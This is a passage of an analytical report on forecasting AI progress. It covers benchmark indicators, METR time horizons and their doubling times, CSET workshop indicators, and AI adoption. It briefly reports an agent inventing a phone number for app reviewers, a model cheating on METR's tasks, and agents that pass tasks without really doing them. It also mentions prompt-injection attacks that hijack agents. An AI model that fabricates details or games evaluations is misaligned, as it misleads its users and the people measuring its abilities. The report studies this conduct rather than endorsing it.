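The *AI 2027* team agrees that there is a gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness, but thinks it is smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor do. The team treats RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

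Both views predict that benchmarks will saturate, so saturation alone gives little reason to prefer either. The same is true of some failures, since neither camp would be very surprised if AI systems still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A benchmark can still be informative if the two camps expect different things to follow from a high score. For example, if AI research sped up after AI saturated RE-Bench, that would support *AI 2027*, whereas several more years of research at the same pace would support *AI as Normal Technology*.

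### Shared policies without triggers

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agree that nobody has solved alignment and that it needs more research. In the meantime, both say people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give any system enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. Both oppose giving current systems autonomous control of data centers, nuclear weapons, companies or government decisions. *AI 2027* says it might make sense to hand over some important decisions later, once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are safe.

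AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology would also require developers to be open about their safety measures and have independent auditors evaluate systems during and after training. Both support protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models, and both call for governments to hire enough technical experts to follow what AI can do and how it is spreading. They generally welcome the spread of AI through the economy because it brings benefits and helps people learn about AI's weaknesses. They also agree that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic and that governments should watch for it.

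None of these is an if-then policy. Both camps recommend them whatever happens, which is probably why they could agree. They say what signs of a secret acceleration governments should look for, but not what governments should do when they find one. Their remaining disagreement would matter most at that point. The *AI 2027* team considers it extremely important to solve alignment first, because they expect other means of control to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor have more confidence in those other means.

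### What Narayanan said would change his mind

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published seven months before the joint statement, Cotra and Narayanan (2025) discussed more specific evidence. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, asked Narayanan how he would react if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026 that worked out of the box and did tasks like sending emails and booking flights well enough that he would want to use it. He answered that this would "significantly change my evaluation". He recalled that many people had expected such assistants within a week of GPT-4's release, but that reliability, cost and attacks that hijack an agent through hidden instructions had held them back. If developers overcame all these barriers within a year or two, even for one application, he would want to understand how.

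In a test in early 2026, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 create a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent wrote the app, filled in Apple's forms, put a privacy policy online and got the app through review. It also lost track of login details the researchers had given it, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for one. The result was impressive but falls short of Narayanan's condition, because few people would want an assistant that makes up their phone number, and the agent did not work out of the box. The researchers spent about eight hours setting it up.

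If the assistant appeared, Narayanan would have to reconsider, but its absence would not reassure Cotra. She worries that companies will put their effort into automating AI research and won't bother to build a good assistant until automated research makes it easy.

Narayanan thinks AI has to learn many skills by doing real tasks in real organizations, which puts a "speed limit" on progress. Evidence against this would include training on games that carried over well to open-ended tasks, or an agent that planned weddings reliably after learning almost entirely in a lab. The agent would count even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he does not expect high costs to last. He would also look for a model that learned a new language to human fluency from a phrasebook.

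Cotra also suggested a case closer to the *AI 2027* scenario, in which outsiders could see inside AI companies and found that AI systems were rapidly taking over as team leaders, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. Narayanan replied that this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. This is probably the most useful of his answers because such evidence would shift both sides' views in the same direction and could appear before the rest of the world felt much effect. But outsiders can't see it without the companies' cooperation.

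Narayanan also accepted, with conditions, that a test result could justify stopping development. Cotra described a hypothetical experiment in which AI guided random high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan would prefer to control the materials and thought a pause was one of the least effective responses. But he could see a case for some kind of pause if the evidence was compelling and openly available models couldn't do the same thing. On cyberattacks, he would consider slowing down if more capable AI gave attackers a growing advantage over defenders. He wanted someone to measure this regularly, using tests like the two-year contest between automated systems that the US defense research agency DARPA ran until 2016.

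### Newman's slow and fast scenarios

Steve Newman, who later helped organize the CSET workshop, wrote the most systematic early list. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (January 2025), he described the slowest and fastest scenarios he could defend and looked for differences between them that the public would be able to see. He defined AGI as AI that can replace people at a reasonable cost in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs.

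In his slow scenario, models keep improving at self-contained problems with clear answers, such as mathematics and coding, but not at much else. People learn to separate out parts of their work and give them to AI. Agents remain unreliable well past 2030. AI companies use AI wherever they can, but it only doubles the pace at which their researchers make the conceptual breakthroughs they need. By 2035 the economy has changed significantly, but the world is still organized in broadly the same way.

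In the fast scenario, AI generates most of its own training data and does more and more of the research, so computing power can substitute for both data and talent. Agents become truly useful in 2026. Even in this scenario, Newman had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028.

He thought the most important difference was how much AI was speeding up AI research, but he doubted that anyone outside the leading companies would be able to see it. His public indicators of the fast scenario were:

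- "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improve steadily and become good at tasks without clear right answers;
- AI can do work that depends on information scattered across a company, such as drafting its next marketing campaign;
- systems make fewer silly mistakes and become harder to trick;
- many people use agents that plan and work for hours, and later longer;
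- users give AI longer and longer tasks and find the results worth the wait and the cost;
- AI spreads beyond early adopters because it fits into a workplace much as a new employee would;
- at least one larger model is much better than its predecessors across the board;
- spending on data centers keeps growing geometrically;
- at least one fundamentally new technique appears each year, preferably one that lets models keep learning or retrieve and record information as they work.

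Newman expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026 if the world was on the fast path. Slow and unreliable progress on several would be strong evidence against that path. This is a better test than most because it has dates and can count against either side. It also allows for the possibility that regulation and habit keep AI out of most workplaces without slowing AI research at all, in which case slow adoption would be weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

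But Newman set few thresholds. He didn't define "major progress" or name anyone to judge it, so two people could score the same year differently. For example, Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment from January 2026 in which hundreds of agents worked for a week and wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. The browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for public use. Someone who expects fast progress could count that as major progress toward long tasks, while someone who expects slow progress could take it as a sign that agents are still unreliable.

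### The fourteen indicators from the CSET workshop

The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026), found broad agreement among participants that a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI research was possible and that people should prepare for it now, though they differed widely on how likely it was. Because an acceleration could happen inside companies with few outward signs until its products began to affect everyone else, the participants drew up indicators. The report gives fourteen of them in three groups.

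| Indicator | Easy to collect now | Especially valuable |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad AI abilities** | | |
| Completing tasks that take people a long time | Yes | Yes |
| Completing "messy" tasks | | Yes |
| Absorbing new facts, skills and ideas while working | | Yes |
| **Benchmarks for AI research** | | |
| Software and hardware engineering | Yes | |
| Conducting experiments | Yes | |
| Coming up with ideas | | |
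| Strategy and leadership | | |
| **Signs inside AI companies** | | |
| How companies divide their research spending | | |
| Whom they hire and lay off | | |
| Size and sophistication of the tasks they give to AI | | Yes |
| Which tasks AI research involves | | |
| Gap between internal and public models | Yes | |
| Pace of progress in AI research | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers' impressions | Yes | Yes |

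The first two groups may give early warning, because a model has to be able to do a task before a company can rely on it for that task. METR already publishes a series of time horizon measurements for long tasks. A messy task is one with vague instructions, a lot of background to absorb, other people to deal with or no clear measure of success. Few tests cover such tasks because they are hard to specify and score.

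The benchmarks form a ladder from engineering up to strategy. The workshop organizers knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, coming up with ideas and setting research direction. AI might not make much visible progress on these until shortly before it could automate everything. Toner and colleagues suggest timing how long AI takes to climb the lower rungs, which would give some evidence of when it might reach the top.

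Signs inside companies reflect what happens in practice but tend to come late. A company that laid off junior engineers while hiring research scientists would show that it expected AI to replace the engineers first. If automation came quickly, though, AI could sideline human staff before hiring figures changed. Companies also control most of this information. Only three of the fourteen indicators are both easy to collect and especially valuable, and two of those three depend on what companies and their employees are willing to share.

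### Why more data may not settle the dispute

Toner and colleagues wanted better data but doubted that it would bring the two sides together in time. Participants kept talking past each other because they had different models of how AI research works. The report describes four:

| Model | What AI takes over | What happens to progress | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | A growing share, then everything | It keeps accelerating | Less and less |
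| Fizzle | A growing share | Gains shrink and abilities level off early | Less and less |
| Amdahl's law | Some kinds of work but not others | The remaining human work limits it | The tasks AI can't do |
| Expanding pie | A growing share of existing tasks | It may be very rapid | New tasks that AI can't yet do |

All four predict that AI will do more and more of the work in the early years. Each side can also explain away evidence that seems to contradict its view. If models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, a skeptic attributes this to the limits of their intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress blames poor software and predicts that better tools will fix it. If AI automates many research tasks, those who expect fast progress think this will speed up the automation of the rest. Skeptics can answer that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so automating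 them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, shows why the share of automated work is a weak indicator. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speedup is:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If AI does half the work instantly, research goes only twice as fast, which is the speedup in Newman's slow scenario. If AI does 90% of the work 100 times faster, research goes about nine times faster. A hundredfold speedup requires AI to do at least 99% of the work. An explosion and a lasting bottleneck could therefore look much the same until people were doing only a few percent of the work, and by then there might be little time to respond.

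But the argument is weaker for other indicators, such as the pace of progress, where the explosion and fizzle models make different predictions. Suppose each round of improvements speeds up research enough to make the next round 20% larger. The gains are then 1, 1.2 and 1.44, and they keep growing. If each round is instead 20% smaller than the last, the gains are 1, 0.8 and 0.64, and their total never exceeds five times the first. By the third round, the gain in the first case is more than twice the gain in the second. Companies have begun to track something similar, the amount of computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard. The comparison would have to allow for growth in staff and computing power, which can speed up research without help from AI.

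Another of the fourteen indicators is whether, after several years, people are still stuck on the same few tasks, which would support Amdahl's law, or keep moving to new kinds of work, which would support the expanding pie. People can also make the excuses testable by attaching dates to them. Someone who blames bad software for a model's failure at using a mouse could say how soon the model should succeed once the software improves.

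None of this rules out a bottleneck that hasn't yet appeared. Toner and colleagues point out that researchers who see no bottleneck can't easily tell whether none exists or one has yet to take effect. Their finding holds for long-range forecasts, but it doesn't mean that evidence is useless. Narayanan, a skeptic, told Cotra that broad reliance on AI inside companies would change his views.

The two sides also disagree about what would happen after AI automated AI research. Some workshop participants thought it obvious that a system able to automate AI research would be good at many other things. Others thought it would need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error, before it could run a factory or develop a drug. That delay could give governments time to act. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence depends largely on the delay, so measurements of AI research alone cannot fully test their view.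 Toner and colleagues propose measuring how much data AI needs to learn an unfamiliar task and how well training in simulations carries over to the real world. Narayanan suggested similar tests to Cotra.

### What the indicators have shown since

According to Anthropic's automation index, the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models "lead" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, with people still supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct its work.

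Self-reported figures like these deserve some caution because, as Toner and colleagues note, companies may share information selectively to attract investment. In July, OpenAI advertised that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had saved researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller one, but didn't mention this in the 81-page document on the models' safety and abilities. The rise in Anthropic's index is also hard to interpret. If the 26% were a share of working time, and AI did that part instantly but helped with nothing else, research would go only about 35% faster. The true figure could be higher because AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower because people have to check its work.

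Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide more independent evidence in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They note that many forecasts of explosive progress, including *AI 2027* and a 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, suppose that AI systems will soon do AI research. To test whether agents could do a whole project, they took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a model's data has changed in character. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on model use and access to extra computing power. The original researchers then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

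The human graders rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had good initial ideas, similar to those of the original researchers, but dropped them after small and inadequate experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats instead of rethinking their approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same ways.

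The engineering went far better than expected. Before the results were known, the researchers asked twelve collaborators for predictions, and nine of the eleven who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. In fact, the agents repaired faulty computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments, and overcame every technical obstacle except one software bug. The collaborators had given a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

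The test was not neutral, because Narayanan and Kapoor helped write it up, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers. Two papers are also a very small sample. But the researchers published the reviews and much of the underlying material so that others could judge, and the grades were too low for a modest bias to explain. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, so the result may not hold for long.

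The agents managed the two lower rungs of the CSET ladder and failed on the upper two. This is compatible with Anthropic's 26%, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of their work is open-ended research and how much is improving a number that a computer can check. Agents have already beaten human experts at some tasks where a computer can check the result.

The result also illustrates the workshop's finding about data. A skeptic can say that judgment is the bottleneck and that faster engineering won't remove it. Someone who expects fast progress can reply that engineering looked like a bottleneck to most of the collaborators until the agents did it. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers might get past the judgment bottleneck by using AI reviewers' verdicts to train agents, if the reviewers can reliably recognize poor research. But both papers in the test were bad, so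 it couldn't show whether the reviewers would recognize a good one.

### The promised joint metrics

The two camps ended their statement by promising to keep working together on metrics that would show which future was coming. They do not seem to have published any. The closest thing is CRUX, a project that Kapoor and colleagues launched in 2026 to test AI on long, realistic tasks every month or two. Its first test was the App Store experiment, and a later one was the study of the two NeurIPS papers. Newman and Toner take part, along with researchers who have a range of expectations about AI, but nobody from the *AI 2027* team co-wrote either publication.

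CRUX can show that AI has become able to do something new, but each test uses only one or a few attempts at a different task, so the results can't show how quickly models are improving or reliably rank one model above another. Neither camp has said what value of any indicator would change its mind. When Anthropic's figure rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, they hadn't agreed beforehand on whether that was fast enough to count against the slow view, or on what anyone should do about it.

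The survey of CRUX collaborators suggests a modest way to start. Members of both camps could predict the results of the next test, including how many months will pass before an agent writes a paper that the original researchers would accept. They could also say in advance how much an early or late success would change their forecasts for AI research as a whole.

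## Task time horizons as an early signal

Some people expect low risk because they think technical progress is too slow to produce capable AI soon. The best-known measure of that progress is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the team behind *AI 2027* called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". If progress stalls, the time horizon should stop growing. While it keeps doubling at a steady rate, we can estimate when AI will reach a given length of task and how much time is left to prepare.

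A rising time horizon bears on only this one reason to expect low AI risk, so it should do little to change the minds of the 2023 skeptics or of Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't rely on that reason.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of experience, to complete self-contained tasks as quickly as they can, and records how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks.

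An AI agent then attempts each task six times. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs where the agent passed without really doing the task.

METR now has a success rate for tasks of many different lengths and fits a logistic curve to them. The curve uses the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and one way to write it is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

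Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, which is h / 4^(1/b). A model with an h of 16 hours and a b of 1 should succeed on 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

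A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as the time an AI system can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour math problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. The human times are those of a skilled newcomer, such as a freelancer, who takes longer than someone who already knows the project.

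### The trend depends on where it starts

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week, on new tasks |

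The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had inflated some recent values by up to about a fifth. The last row comes from a new round of tests that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on November 20, 2026. According to The Information's account of this work, cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the length of tasks that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, so the last two rows are not strictly comparable.

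In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In the January 2026 update, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), 131 days for models since 2023 (7-fold) and 89 days for models since 2024 (17-fold). Later estimates are close to four months, or eightfold growth a year. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for the 80% time horizon, and Anthropic estimated roughly four months.

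Whether progress is "accelerating" therefore depends on the comparison. A four-month doubling time is faster than the seven-month trend but slower than the 89-day one. Estimates from short windows reflect a real change quickly, but they rest on few models. *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that METR's first estimate of a faster recent rate used only six data points. The post attributes the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. It forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, because companies can multiply their spending on one kind of training quickly only while it is a small part of the total.

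The scale may also exaggerate some of the change. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve, and finds that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may come from the scale. But the scale can't explain the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, when the time horizon doubled about 3.6 times in less than a year, all of it beyond that range.

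*General capability and capabilities generally* makes the broader objection that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, so they can't show whether progress is accelerating. Human working time is at least a unit that people understand. A policy can use it without assuming that every doubling is an equal gain in ability, though the policy must still assume that doublings will continue at a similar rate.

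METR faced the baseline problem again when it studied Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the company's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate, but says that the internal models rule this out. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

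The acceleration may also be narrow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found it on three metrics that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons themselves differ widely. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR warned that the data for many of those fields were less robust.

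None of this is evidence of a stall, but a stall would be hard to predict because the early part of a curve that later levels off looks exponential. METR does not fit such a curve to its data because small differences in the early points would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

### From a doubling time to a lead time

If the time horizon is now H and doubles every D months, then after t months it will be H × 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to a threshold T and solving for t gives the lead time:

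lead time = D × log₂(T/H)

Suppose a government sets a trigger at a time horizon of 16 hours to warn of AI that can do a month of human work, about 167 hours. After the trigger is reached, the time horizon must still grow 10.4-fold, or 3.38 doublings, to reach a month.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Lead time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | 10 months |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 12 months |
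| 4 months | 8-fold | 13.5 months |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 24 months |

Counting from METR's March 2026 test of Mythos Preview, AI would reach a time horizon of one work month in January 2027 on the fastest trend and in March 2028 on the slowest. A government using the fastest trend would therefore expect less than half as long to prepare as one using the slowest, even though both started from the same measurement and differed only in the time window they chose for the trend.

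In this formula, errors in the doubling time change the lead time most. The lead time is 14 months longer if the doubling time is seven months than if it is 89 days. If the measured time horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the lead time changes by one doubling, or four months on the middle trend. Steady acceleration would matter less over so few doublings. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, starting from four months, the lead time would fall from 13.5 months to 12.

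Delays in measuring models and publishing the results use up some of the lead time. METR published its time-horizon estimate for Mythos Preview on May 8, about two months after the test. It measures public models when it has the capacity, and by August 2026 it still had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Companies also have internal models stronger than their public ones, so published estimates can lag well behind the best systems.

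The November result provides a rough check. If a working week is 40 hours, AI needs about two more doublings to reach a work month. At 3.6 months per doubling from Astra's release in September, that would happen in April 2027. The four-month trend from Mythos Preview gives almost the same date.

A work month is an arbitrary threshold, since nobody has shown that danger begins there. A model could help with a serious attack long before it could do a month of programming. The formula gives the time until models reach a measured level of ability, which is useful for planning only if there is a separate reason to care about that level.

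### Why a trigger on this number would be fragile

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks used for its May result. A curve can locate the 50% point well only if there are enough tasks on both sides of it. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond them, and a few lucky or unlucky results can change the estimate a lot. METR had acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less and that it needed much longer ones.

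Human timings become scarce at the same point. Of the 31 long tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*, only five have measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. Longer tests also take more work to build. Timing three people on each of 20 month-long tasks would take about 10,000 hours, or five years of work for one person. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the test tasks have to lengthen just as fast for the tests to stay useful.

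METR's confidence interval for Mythos Preview's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the model might have been a few months behind the trend or well ahead of it.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026, was even harder to measure because it cheated on some of the tasks. Its estimated time horizon is higher if these runs count as successes rather than failures. METR's estimate was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating, and METR considered none of these figures robust. The choice of scoring is partly a matter of judgment. A run in which the model cheated is weak evidence of whether it could have done the task honestly, but a model that finds an unintended way to pass may be more worrying than one that fails.

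| Starting value | Lead time to 167 hours at a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, bottom of the interval (8.5 hours) | 17 months |
| Mythos Preview, top of the interval (55 hours) | 6 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, lowest value (11 hours) | 16 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, middle value (71 hours) | 5 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest value (over 270 hours) | Already past |

Changing the set of tasks can change a model's measured time horizon. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the January 2026 set. METR says the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. That is reassuring for researchers, but a company whose model was just below a legal threshold would have good reason to dispute the choice of tasks.

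A rule could deal with some of these problems by fixing the tasks and the treatment of cheating in advance. It would also have to specify what happens when a model is too capable for the test to measure. Counting that result as meeting the trigger will cause more false alarms, but not counting it could mean that a dangerous model fails to trigger the rule because the test was too easy. When the value could be anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours, the first response should be limited to further testing.

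### The 50% bar

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has objected that a 50% success rate is too low a bar. Few employers would keep someone who failed at half of their assignments. The chance of success also falls when a job has several steps. An agent that succeeds half the time at each of ten independent steps will complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. Even at 80% per step, it will complete all ten only about 11% of the time.

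METR also reports the 80% time horizon, which has followed a very similar trend. For Mythos Preview it was about four hours, at most a quarter of the 50% value. Using the 80% horizon would therefore delay crossing any given threshold by about two doublings, or eight months on the four-month trend. A model can succeed consistently on some tasks near its 50% time horizon and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who learned which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those.

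Marcus's objection is stronger for very high reliability. If the curve in the earlier example still held at 99% reliability, a model with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% time horizon of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% value, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the 99% time horizon to follow a similar trend, but it has not shown this.

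The success rate an AI agent needs depends on the consequences of failure. An attacker who can try a hundred times without being noticed may need only a 5% success rate, and a research team can use an unreliable agent if it can quickly check the results, but a hospital can't rely on an agent that often fails. Time horizons measured at a 50% success rate are therefore more relevant to misuse and to research with checkable results than to replacing workers. A skeptic who accepts this can still reasonably doubt that most jobs are close to automation.

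### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

A benchmark is a poor signal of how close capable AI is if its scores double while performance at real work doesn't improve. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, raised this problem in September 2026. OpenAI had published success rates for tasks that its own researchers gave to AI, and he interpreted them as flat.

OpenAI's newer estimates show success rates rising, whereas its earlier figures could be read as flat. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI had updated its method since September, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

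By November, Naam accepted that performance was growing but argued that it was far lower, and growing much more slowly, than benchmarks indicated. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that the 80% time horizon for real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates for current models are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR knew that its times were longer than an expert would need, but put that gap at up to tenfold.

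A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the forecasts by about 20 months, the time that five doublings take on the four-month trend. Naam's case depends mainly on his claim that the gap is widening, which can be roughly tested with OpenAI's figures. Fitting METR's type of curve to the March and October success rates, and treating the two groups of tasks as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints of their ranges), gives a 50% time horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes. That is a doubling every five months, fairly close to METR's trend. The 80% time horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

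Naam and his opponents could therefore both be right about growth, because he measures it at 80% success. On these figures, AI became much more likely to complete a long task but only slightly more reliable on short ones. The calculation is crude, since only two points determine each curve and the 80% values lie well outside the range of those points. But it suggests that the 50% and 80% trends, which run in parallel on METR's tasks, may diverge in real work. An average also hides large differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models.

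METR's November tests point to a similar gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They had improved at designing evaluations, though. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its staff's work and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

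The slow growth of dependable real-world performance is the best evidence in this dispute that capable AI is far off. OpenAI now publishes this evidence repeatedly, so later results could undermine that view. If the 80% time horizon for real work began to double every four or five months, Naam's main argument would fail.

### Forecasts against results

Forecasters have tended to expect slower growth than METR then measured. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives one forecaster's predictions from early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon, about five hours. The older trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster raised this to 24 hours to allow for faster growth, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In May, Mythos Preview passed the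 20th percentile with more than seven months of the year left. In November, METR reported a time horizon of a working week, which is about equal to the 80th percentile. The forecaster didn't take the exact values literally, and METR had changed its tasks by then, but the error was large for a forecast that already allowed for faster growth.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its larger panel in April and May 2026, when METR published its result for Mythos Preview. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute has since acknowledged that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The forecast dates could still be consistent with METR's trend, because the survey's definition of AGI required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly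 non-physical occupation, and a model could do a month of programming while remaining poor at much of that work.

Forecasts in this form would also make a better premise trigger than a fixed number of hours. A skeptic who publishes an 80th percentile for each of the next few years has said in advance which results would surprise her. One result above her 80th percentile could be bad luck or a faulty test, but two in a row should happen only about 4% of the time if her forecasts are sound and the surprises are independent. A government could agree to start preparing after two such results in a row, without first deciding which doubling time is correct.

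## Deployment speed and slow regulation as signals

Even an AI that can complete long tasks changes little outside the laboratory until people use it. Two of the common defeaters, that AI spreads slowly and that institutions adapt in time, are about this deployment. Someone who relies on both needs to compare how fast AI is deployed with how fast rules are made. Rules that take five years arrive in time if hospitals and power companies take ten years to hand important decisions to AI, but too late if they take two.

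### What the slow view predicts

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods, innovation in building applications with them, and the diffusion of those applications through society. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, gives an example in which a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption by individuals and later adaptation by organizations. He suggests tracking methods with benchmarks, applications with "uplift studies" (which compare people working with and without AI), early adoption with surveys, and adaptation with economic indicators.

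The account is consistent with benchmark scores rising quickly, but it predicts that survey results will follow more slowly and economic indicators more slowly still. If those delays shrank to a few months, that would be strong evidence against the account.

A fast product launch would not count against the claim that AI diffuses slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

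### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. It has changed the question twice since 2025 (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

| What the survey asks about | Period | Firms answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| AI in "producing goods or services" | Until November 2025 | About 9% in mid-2025 |
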